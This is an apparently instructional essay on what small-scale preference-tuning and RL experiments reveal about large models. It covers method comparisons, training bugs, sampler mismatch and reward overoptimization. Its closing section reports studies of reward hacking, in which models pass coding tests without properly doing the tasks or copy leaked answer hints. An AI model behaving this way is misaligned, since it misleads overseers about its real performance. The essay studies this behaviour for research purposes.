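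The data can't support a conclusion that strong. Ordinary DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs. A version with a similar spread would have to beat it by about 6 points to pass Li's threshold. ORPO, another relative of DPO, led by 4.1 points and did not pass. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but with this much variation the chance would be tiny. For 12 of the versions, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, so it isn't clear why their scores varied. The experiment gives no good reason to prefer one of the 19 alternatives, but it doesn't show that they are equal.

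The choice of test also matters. Five of Li's methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. With 5,000 MATH problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so the differences on that test are too small to rank the methods reliably.

### Tülu 3's trials

Tülu 3 compared algorithms at 8 billion parameters, starting from an early SFT model and training on UltraFeedback. It scored the results by averaging over a broad set of benchmarks.

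| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | none | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

SimPO did worse than the SFT model with both settings, so its first place in Li's strict scores at 7 billion parameters doesn't generalise to this recipe. Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model. Like SimPO, it divides log-probabilities by response length, but it keeps the reference model and has no target margin.

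This isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms, though. The developers were looking for a recipe that worked, and they tried six settings for length-normalised DPO but only one for ordinary DPO. Length-normalised DPO's best and worst settings differed by 10.5 points, far more than the gap between its best result and ordinary DPO's. Its best score also came from a single pass through the data, and with the same learning rate and β but three passes, it scored 53.4. The developers tested ordinary DPO only with three passes, so it might also have beaten the SFT model if they had stopped it earlier.

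Students can make the same mistake on a small model by tuning the method that interests them and running the others once with default settings.

### What short runs can predict

Early results on the target model are a much better guide to its best settings than finished results on a smaller model. Mahadik and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and ranked the settings at each one. About 30% of the way through, the correlation between the current ranking and the final overall ranking was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smallest models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the setting that led at that point also finished first, whereas the setting copied from the 1.7-billion-parameter model was nearly the worst.

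Comparing methods early in training saves compute. The researchers report that a full run on the 14B model took about 165 H100 hours on average, so 30% of a run would take about 50 hours, roughly the same as two full runs on the 0.6B model. But early rankings can be unstable. With UltraFeedback, the chat ranking at 1.7B parameters had a correlation of 0.08 with the final ranking after 20% of training and 0.72 after 30%. The early and final rankings also come from the same runs, so they share the same random variation, and early rankings might agree less well with final rankings from new runs.

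For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, predicted later results from the earlier part of a run. They described the success rate R after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of training on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

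They also found that a method that leads early in training can lose later. Allowing the model to write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the performance it could eventually reach. Small batches looked better than large ones early on but later fell behind. A student who compares two versions of GRPO in a short run may therefore learn which one improves faster, but not which one ends up better.

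Each curve applies to a single model and dataset. Khatri and colleagues showed that their recipe was also predictable on a much larger Llama 4 model, but they fitted a new curve to that model's own training. They left the task of finding laws that connect different model sizes to future work. They usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU hours, several times the whole CS224R budget, because including them made the fits less stable. A half-billion-parameter model needs far less compute per step, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but a student would still have to train long enough to see the curve begin to level off.

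*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested predictions on subjects outside the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning. A curve that levels off and one that keeps rising often fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the rising curve, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off.

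## Which training instabilities carry over?

A training run can also fail outright. The reward collapses, the KL divergence shoots up, or the model starts writing answers that never end. How much we can learn about large models from such a failure in a small one depends on its cause. A bug in the loss does the same kind of damage at any size, but other failures rarely appear unless sampling and training run in separate programs, responses are very long, or the run uses hundreds of GPUs.

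### Bugs that act at every size

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 20 coding details that mattered in reproducing OpenAI's early work on training a model to summarise Reddit posts. Lambert and colleagues adopted several of them for Tülu 3's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) stage.

One fix is to turn off dropout, which disables a random part of the network on each training pass to reduce overfitting. Before the first update the model hasn't changed, so the probability ratio that PPO uses to limit each step should be 1 for every token. With dropout, a token might get a probability of 0.30 around the time of sampling and 0.39 during learning, for a ratio of 1.3. That is already past PPO's limit of 1.2, so if the token has a positive advantage, it contributes nothing to the gradient. If this happens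 to most tokens, the gradient almost disappears. Dropout also makes the KL penalty noisy. GPT-2 uses dropout by default and Llama doesn't, so students with older small models are more likely to run into these problems.

Other bugs produce responses that never end. A model stops by producing a special end-of-sequence token. Many training scripts reuse that token as padding, the filler that brings all examples in a batch to the same length. Because SFT ignores padding, it then ignores the real end tokens too, and the model doesn't learn to stop. This causes more trouble in reinforcement learning, because Huang and colleagues' reward models learn to give a meaningful score only at the end token. In one example, the end token scored 0.65, while most earlier tokens scored far below zero. A response cut off at the length limit has no end token and therefore no valid score. Huang and colleagues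 gave such responses a fixed reward of −1. Lambert and colleagues used −10, equal in magnitude to the reward for a correct answer.

The scale of the reward can also cause problems. Whether a correct answer earns 1 or 10 is arbitrary, but without a correction the choice would affect the size of the updates. PPO code therefore usually normalises the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO does this separately for each prompt, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.0, but if only one succeeds, it gets 2.6. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues leave out the division to avoid this extra weighting.

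Loss averaging caused a real problem during the development of Tülu 3. Models trained with the team's own code did worse than models trained elsewhere, and Lambert and colleagues traced much of the gap to the way the popular Transformers library averaged the loss. Suppose a batch contains two responses with n₁ and n₂ tokens and total losses l₁ and l₂. If the GPU processes them together, the loss is

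L = (l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

A GPU without enough memory for both can process them one at a time and combine the results, which is called gradient accumulation. The loss then became

L = ½ · (l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂)

The first formula weights every token equally, while the second weights every response equally. If the responses have 10 and 90 tokens, the second formula gives each token in the shorter response nine times the weight of each token in the longer one. Two students using the same data, batch size and learning rate could therefore get different models just because one has a smaller GPU. Lambert and colleagues fixed this by summing the losses instead of averaging them and adjusting the learning rate to match. A hand-written training loop can easily have the same fault.

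The original form of GRPO has a related problem. It averages the loss within each response, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. Olmo 3 instead averages the loss over all tokens in the batch.

Even with these details in place, some of Huang and colleagues' runs failed. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four seeds for each size and the same learning rate throughout. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, even though their rewards were higher. The summaries the researchers inspected ran words together without spaces.

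Poor reward models could explain why PPO failed on the small chat models, so the failures don't establish that PPO is less stable on small models. Huang and colleagues trained the smaller chat models against smaller reward models, and the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. To test whether the reward models caused the failures, someone would have to train the small chat model against a large reward model.

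### What changes with the seed

Correct code still gives different results with different random seeds. Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's SFT stage with new seeds and compared the average benchmark scores.

| Model | Average score with each seed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9, 60.1 | 0.3 |
| 70B | 70.0, 71.8, 72.6 | 2.6 |

The results could easily look like this even if larger models were no more sensitive to the seed. Without the run that scored 70.0, the range at 70B would be only 0.8. If one run in ten went badly at either size, the chance of five good runs at 8B and at least one bad run in three at 70B would be about 16%.

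Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since the 70B model was trained with a lower learning rate. Huang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite trend, because the PPO runs that failed used the smallest model they tested.

The 70B range is still a reason to doubt small improvements. DPO raised the 70B model's average by about 3 points and RLVR by only 0.1, so anyone relying on a single comparison could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method. Lambert and colleagues kept the best SFT run at each size, which is sensible for building a model but slightly inflates the reported score. Students should be equally suspicious when different seeds give exactly the same score, which was the symptom of the seed bug in OXRL.

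### Stale samples

In a typical one-GPU exercise, the model generates responses, is trained on them, and then generates new ones with its updated weights. Alternating these steps in a large run would leave many GPUs idle. Olmo 3's reasoning models generated responses of up to 32,000 tokens, averaging more than 10,000. In one representative run, generating a batch took about 1,000 seconds and training on it took 125.

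Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 therefore both generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs. In this asynchronous training, the model learns from responses generated by slightly older versions of itself. Tülu 3 always trains on the second-latest batch, so the delay is consistent. Olmo 3 updates the generating model's weights in the middle of a response, so one response can come from several versions of the model. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, these mid-response updates more than doubled generation speed.

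The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the weight is 1.5. Developers usually cap this weight so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested this mismatch at classroom size by training Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from CS224R. In one condition, the sampler kept its initial weights throughout. In another, it had the current weights but ran in 8-bit precision, which slightly distorts the probabilities. They also tried score centering, which subtracts the average update at each position to remove the part of the update that would occur even if every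 possible token were equally good.

| Correction | Accuracy with a low-precision sampler | Accuracy with a stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO's limit on the ratio | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with fresh samples at normal precision. Two methods fully or almost fully repaired the damage from low precision, but none fully repaired the damage from stale weights. Li and colleagues explain this difference with a feedback loop. The error from low precision stays about the same size, but with a stale sampler, each biased update moves the current model further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance sampling worked until step 11. By then a few tokens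 had such large weights that the batch's effective sample size was less than half its actual size.

The test set had only 64 puzzles, so small differences in the table mean little. A sampler 40 steps behind is also much staler than Tülu 3's. PPO failed completely partly because this version compares the current model with the model just before each batch, rather than with the stale sampler. In other work that Li and colleagues discuss, PPO did train with stale samples. They also cite evidence that whether asynchronous GRPO collapses depends on the delay multiplied by the learning rate, so a longer delay requires a lower learning rate.

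### When two programs disagree

Large runs usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. They may use different numerical precision or add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which ones the model uses.

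*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of mismatched probabilities by using VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with a simple policy-gradient method. With vLLM as the generation program, the model improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same setup reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

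Small models can fail in the same way. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained using GRPO, its reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. Students who generate responses with the training code largely avoid this problem. Those who use vLLM can run into it, though a short exercise may end before the damage is visible.

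The usual warning signs didn't help much in the run that collapsed. The trainer recomputed the old probability of each sampled token instead of using vLLM's value, so the ratio started at 1, as it should, and the KL estimates stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward fell. A student who checks the starting ratio would catch dropout but miss this mismatch between the trainer and vLLM. Comparing their probabilities directly would reveal it, but the student should look at the largest differences as well as the average, because the average difference was small while some tokens differed by nearly 1 in log-probability, a factor of about 2.7.

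Errors in token log-probabilities accumulate over long responses. Suppose each token's log-probability has an independent random error of about 0.01. Over 100 tokens, the errors typically add up to about 0.1, which changes the probability of the whole response by roughly 10%. Over 10,000 tokens, they add up to about 1, which changes it by a factor of about 2.7. Systematic errors would grow much faster because they wouldn't partly cancel.

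In the VeXact experiments, the best correction nearly matched VeXact. It capped the importance weights and discarded any response whose total mismatch was too large. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes adjusting the learning-rate schedule when the average response length surges, which it identifies as an early sign of instability. It reports better peak performance than with importance sampling. It also argues that the mismatch changes as the model trains. Li and colleagues found that the numerical part stayed roughly constant, but their runs lasted only 40 steps, which may be too short to see it grow.

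### Olmo 3's stabilisers

Ettinger and colleagues started from GRPO and made several changes to keep long runs stable and efficient.

| Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Average the loss over all tokens in the batch | Response length affects how much each token counts |
| Don't divide advantages by the standard deviation | Very easy and very hard prompts get too much weight |
| Use capped importance weights | The generation and training programs give different probabilities |
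| Replace groups in which every response has the same reward | These groups provide no gradient, so the useful batch shrinks |
| Raise the upper limit on the probability ratio | The limit holds back increases in a token's probability |
| Remove the KL penalty | The penalty restricts updates |

In a separate mathematics run, replacing uninformative groups, a technique called active sampling, kept the batch full and made the loss much less variable.

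The evidence for importance weights in Olmo 3 itself is less clear. The original run for the 7B reasoning model used neither these weights nor mid-response updates, and took about 15 days. A repeat with the newer system performed about as well and took 6 days. The original run evidently didn't need the weights, but the faster system may have needed them to correct for mid-response updates.

Ettinger and colleagues report that removing the KL penalty caused neither instability nor overoptimization. Their rewards came from programs and a 32-billion-parameter judge, so a student with a small reward model can't assume the same result.

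The preference stage also affected stability. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, reinforcement learning was steadier when it started from a DPO model trained to write concisely. Runs that started from a DPO model with longer answers and higher benchmark scores tended to become unstable or get worse sooner. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the concise model made better use of the 8,000-token limit on responses.

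### Exploding KL and failing hardware

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3's 70B model with RLVR at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, a third of the 8B model's, and its KL divergence stayed well below 1. They report that in early trials with a higher rate, the KL could explode at the start and cause a noticeable drop in average scores. They don't give that rate or the size of the drop, so this doesn't show that 70B models are more fragile than 8B ones. A student can cause a similar explosion in a small model by raising the learning rate, which is good practice in recognising one but won't show which rate is safe at 70B.

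Hardware failures become more likely as a run uses more GPUs or lasts longer. Suppose a GPU fails once every 10,000 hours on average. A ten-hour exercise on one GPU would have a 0.1% chance of being interrupted. Tülu 3's 405B reinforcement learning run, which took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, would have about a 69% chance. Lambert and colleagues had to restart 405B training fairly often because of hardware failures, and they also had problems with communication between GPUs. Olmo 3's first 32B reasoning model lost at least one day of a roughly five-day reinforcement learning run to stability problems.

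### How to read a small run

Some symptoms are worth learning on a small model because they point to the same causes at any size.

| Symptom | What to check first |
|---|---|
| The probability ratio isn't close to 1 before the first update | Dropout, or different settings for the two probability calculations |
| More and more responses reach the length limit | Whether SFT trains on the end token, and how unfinished responses get their reward |
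| The loss changes when only gradient accumulation changes | Whether the code averages over tokens or responses |
| Few groups contain both high and low rewards | Whether the problems are too hard or too easy |
| Reward falls while KL stays flat | The generation program's own probabilities |

If none of these symptoms appears, the student can be more confident in the code, but not in how the method would behave in a large asynchronous run. A few hundred steps with short answers and fresh samples are a weak test of the method. Even the 30-billion-parameter model trained with vLLM was still improving at step 280.

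An unstable run can be just as misleading. Before blaming the model's size, the student should repeat the run with another seed and, if the reward comes from a small reward model, with a better reward model.

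## Does overoptimization look the same at small scale?

A stable run can still overoptimize, and you can't tell from the reward curve alone because the reward keeps climbing. Finding the point where more training starts to make the outputs worse requires a second measure that training doesn't use. Collecting human ratings throughout many runs would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold model in place of human annotators, as Wolf and colleagues did in their experiment.

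### The gold model and its proxies

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as chosen. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy, the language model being trained against the reward model, against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

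They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 sampling chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34.

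Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a simple curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. R is the gain in average gold score, in standard deviations. The constant a sets how fast the score rises, and b sets how fast the gain erodes. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the KL setting.)

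Quality grows roughly with √KL as long as the proxy picks the right responses. This is because the best of n draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to log n − 1 for large n.

The PPO curve peaks where its slope, a − b · log d − b, is zero. That happens at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b · d. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5. This is a KL divergence of 20, and the gain there is 0.90. By a KL divergence of 100, the gain has dropped to 0.39. The proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to d, so by then it is more than twice its value at the peak.

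With larger reward models, the peak came at a higher KL divergence. Under PPO, a was almost the same for proxy reward models of all sizes, while b fell smoothly as size increased. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 70 and raises the gain from 0.90 to 1.34.

A fall in the gold score requires a proxy error that gets worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of every increase in the proxy score is real, so the gold score grows more slowly but never drops.

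The amount of preference data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped, but making four passes through the same data did not. A student who trains a reward model on a few hundred pairs may therefore see true quality fall almost as soon as optimization begins, which would teach them little about how a working reward model fails.

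Policy size seemed to matter much less, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a rule. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. In place of the gold score, they used the models' win rates against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

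Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted them well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well. At 6.9 billion parameters, the runs with the loosest constraint peaked after only a quarter of the first epoch. A student who trains for a full epoch and tests only the final model could easily miss the peak.

With the same β, the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters, moved much further from its reference than the larger models did and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

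This may be consistent with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the same network is both the policy and the reward model, with the change in a response's log-probability serving as its reward. Making a DPO model larger therefore also makes its reward model larger, and larger reward models did delay the downturn in the earlier experiments. If this explanation is right, a half-billion-parameter DPO run turns down early because its reward model is small, and the timing of its downturn is a poor guide to a 70-billion-parameter run.

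### Newer tests with larger judges

Both studies used models that are now old. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses per prompt to study how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data.

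In a simplified model where each response's true quality is a random draw from a bell curve, they proved that

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response suits a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 0.01, then 3,000 comparisons give a second term of 4.1, so allowing a KL divergence above about 4 can't raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 8.7, so a hundred times as much data roughly doubles the useful KL divergence but raises the maximum gain by only about 45%.

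Growth was also slow in the experiments. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the peak gain followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Log M fit almost equally well, at 0.990, so the experiment can't distinguish the two, but √M fit much worse, at 0.803. The fit began at 600 comparisons, so newer pretrained models may need less data than the earlier threshold of 2,000. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected among a fixed model's responses and did not train a policy.

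In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov did train policies. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained on Reddit users' votes on short stories. They trained smaller judges on its labels, then used those judges' preferences for online DPO. Some judges reasoned before each verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best gold rating when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130, though the largest policy reached the highest peak. With a judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies did better. The peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the 8-billion-parameter policy may have peaked earlier because it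 was better at exploiting the judge or just because it learned faster.

| Study | What grew | Effect on overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model, 3M to 3B | Later and higher peak |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy, 1.2B to 6B | Peak at nearly the same KL |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO model, 1B to 6.9B | Less of it |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy, 0.6B to 8B, with a fixed reasoning judge | Peak after fewer steps |

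Most classroom exercises use a small reward model and a small policy. The small reward model should make overoptimization start earlier, but the small policy may delay it, so it could start either earlier or later in a classroom run than in production.

Accuracy on a fixed test set was also a poor guide to which judge to use. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge matched the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs partway through its training and on 82.3% after more training, but the policy trained with the earlier version did better. A student who picks the reward model with the highest test accuracy may therefore not get the best policy.

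A looser constraint didn't always do harm, either. In a set of shorter runs with a verdict-only judge, Raychev and colleagues got their best gold rating with the lowest β they tried, 0.002, and their worst with the highest, 0.1. Those runs may have ended before the gold rating would have started to fall.

### Overoptimization with verified rewards

RLVR scores answers with a program instead of a reward model, but the program checks only part of what makes an answer good, and Lambert and colleagues saw overoptimization in Tülu 3 too. They tried values of β from 0.1 down to 0.001 on GSM8K. Lower values produced more drift, and runs with more drift usually had a lower average across all benchmarks. However, in a comparison of rewards with and without a reward model's score, the run with the most drift had the highest average.

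Some 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The GSM8K test problems were not in the training data, so these runs probably did improve at grade-school mathematics, while getting worse at abilities the reward didn't measure. In the gold-model experiments, by contrast, the proxy score rose while the quality it was meant to measure fell.

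The checks on formatting are easier to exploit. Some prompts in Tülu 3's RLVR data require, for example, a certain number of paragraphs or particular words. Lambert and colleagues found that with β at 0.01, the model overoptimized against these checks and produced outputs with no meaningful content.

They contrast this with examples at β = 0.1, which they don't consider overoptimized, but some of those are odd too. One prompt asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, and the response was just the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". Another prompt required the letter e to appear 14 times. The response gave a length of about 15 centimetres and added that the letter appears 14 times, when it appears 15 times.

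Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took this kind of training further in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They used GRPO to train Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model on prompts with one or several constraints each. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The overoptimized response only repeated the keywords in bold, with no attempt at the problem.

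The table shows how the benchmark scores changed. IFEval tests 25 kinds of constraint that were also in the training data, IFBench tests 58 new kinds, and AlpacaEval measures chat quality.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained further on verified constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a reward model as a second check | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

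The model did learn to follow constraints in general, since its score on the new kinds rose by 19 points, but its chat quality dropped by 12. In the last row, Pyatkin and colleagues adjusted the reward for responses that met a constraint, adding 1 if a reward model scored the response above 7 and subtracting 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the chat quality but removed most of the gain on new constraints. Lambert and colleagues had found that adding the reward model's score directly to the verified reward gave noisier results, so how the two are combined may matter.

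### Not every gap comes from reinforcement learning

The released 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scores 82.4 on IFEval but only 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, an earlier set of 52 new constraints. The scores at each stage suggest that RLVR did not cause this gap, even though it trained the model on IFEval's kinds of constraint.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | New constraints |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without the persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 |
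| SFT | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 23.9 |
| After RLVR | 82.4 | 24.3 |

The persona data are synthetic examples written for particular skills, including precise instruction following. Adding them to SFT raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve the score on new constraints. RLVR added little to either score. Most of the gap between the two scores therefore existed before any reinforcement learning, and imitating examples helped create it.

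The new constraints are also harder. Leading models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on the similar IFBench. The difference between 82.4 and 24.3 therefore overstates how much Tülu 3 overfitted. The persona-data comparison is better evidence, because the same change to the data improved scores on one test but not the other.

The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 showed no obvious overoptimization during RLVR, but this isn't evidence that large models are less prone to it. Its GSM8K score was 93.5 both before and after RLVR, and its KL divergence was below 1, so the run may not have gone far enough for performance to start falling.

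### A real pipeline has no gold score

Overoptimization is easier to catch in the gold-model experiments than in production, because researchers can plot true quality on the same graph as the reward. Production developers can't do this, so they have to use evaluations held out from training to infer when quality starts to fall, and each evaluation covers only part of what they care about.

Lambert and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps during RLVR and chose a checkpoint by its scores on competition mathematics and IFEval. At all three sizes, they released a checkpoint from before the end of the run. Choosing by a benchmark turns it into a target, so they kept a second set of benchmarks, including the new constraints, whose scores they didn't look at while developing the models.

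Overoptimization may not have a single turning point. In Pyatkin and colleagues' runs, both measures of instruction following were higher at the end of training, but chat quality was lower. Whether such a model is better depends on what it is for, and plotting a single gold score obscures that judgment.

A gold model can also be wrong. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. When a different, larger judge compared outputs from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, the policies that the gold model favoured won only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. A student who uses a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard gets a clear curve, but it measures only that model's preferences.

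### Can a small model find the loopholes?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy samples. Suppose a loophole requires a response that a small policy produces once in a million samples and a larger policy once in a thousand. In a run with 10,000 samples, the small policy has about a 1% chance of sampling that response, and the larger one almost certainly will. The small run could then look safe only because its policy is too weak to find the loophole.

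Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied agents in four reinforcement learning environments with deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the agents' capability in several ways, including model size and training length. More capable agents often got a higher reward but did worse on the true objective. In some cases, true performance dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so experiments below that threshold would not have revealed the drop.

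Small language models can find simple loopholes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems whose prompts leaked a hint about the answer. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the hint was missing or wrong. Copying text is easy, so this doesn't show that a model of that size would find a subtler flaw, such as a gap in a program's tests.

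Evidence from recent commercial models is mixed and concerns reward hacking, which here means passing a task's tests without properly doing the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that hacking generally increased across releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On 49 programming tasks that every compared model appeared to pass, the share with a confirmed hack rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. The paper presents this as a description of a trend, partly because the rates depend on which loopholes each task left open.

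Other tests found the opposite trend. In *EvilGenie* (2025), hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. All the models scored higher on the visible tests, but the gap was smaller for stronger models.

Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Both *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) found that models tend to hack more on harder tasks. A stronger model is better at finding loopholes but can solve more tasks without them, so its hacking rate on a fixed set of tasks could be higher or lower than a weaker model's.

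The choice of benchmark makes an even larger difference. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* ran the same four models on two older benchmarks. All four hacked 78–100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a hack can pass, but at most 2% on EvilGenie. A hacking rate from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often a model hacks on others.

These benchmarks also compare finished models, and newer models differ from older ones in training as well as capability. Developers may have trained some of them specifically not to hack. The experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues are closer to the student's situation because they changed the policy's capability while keeping the flawed reward or judge the same. Both suggest that a stronger policy can exploit a reward that a weaker one does not, though in the experiments by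 Raychev and colleagues the larger policy may only have learned faster.

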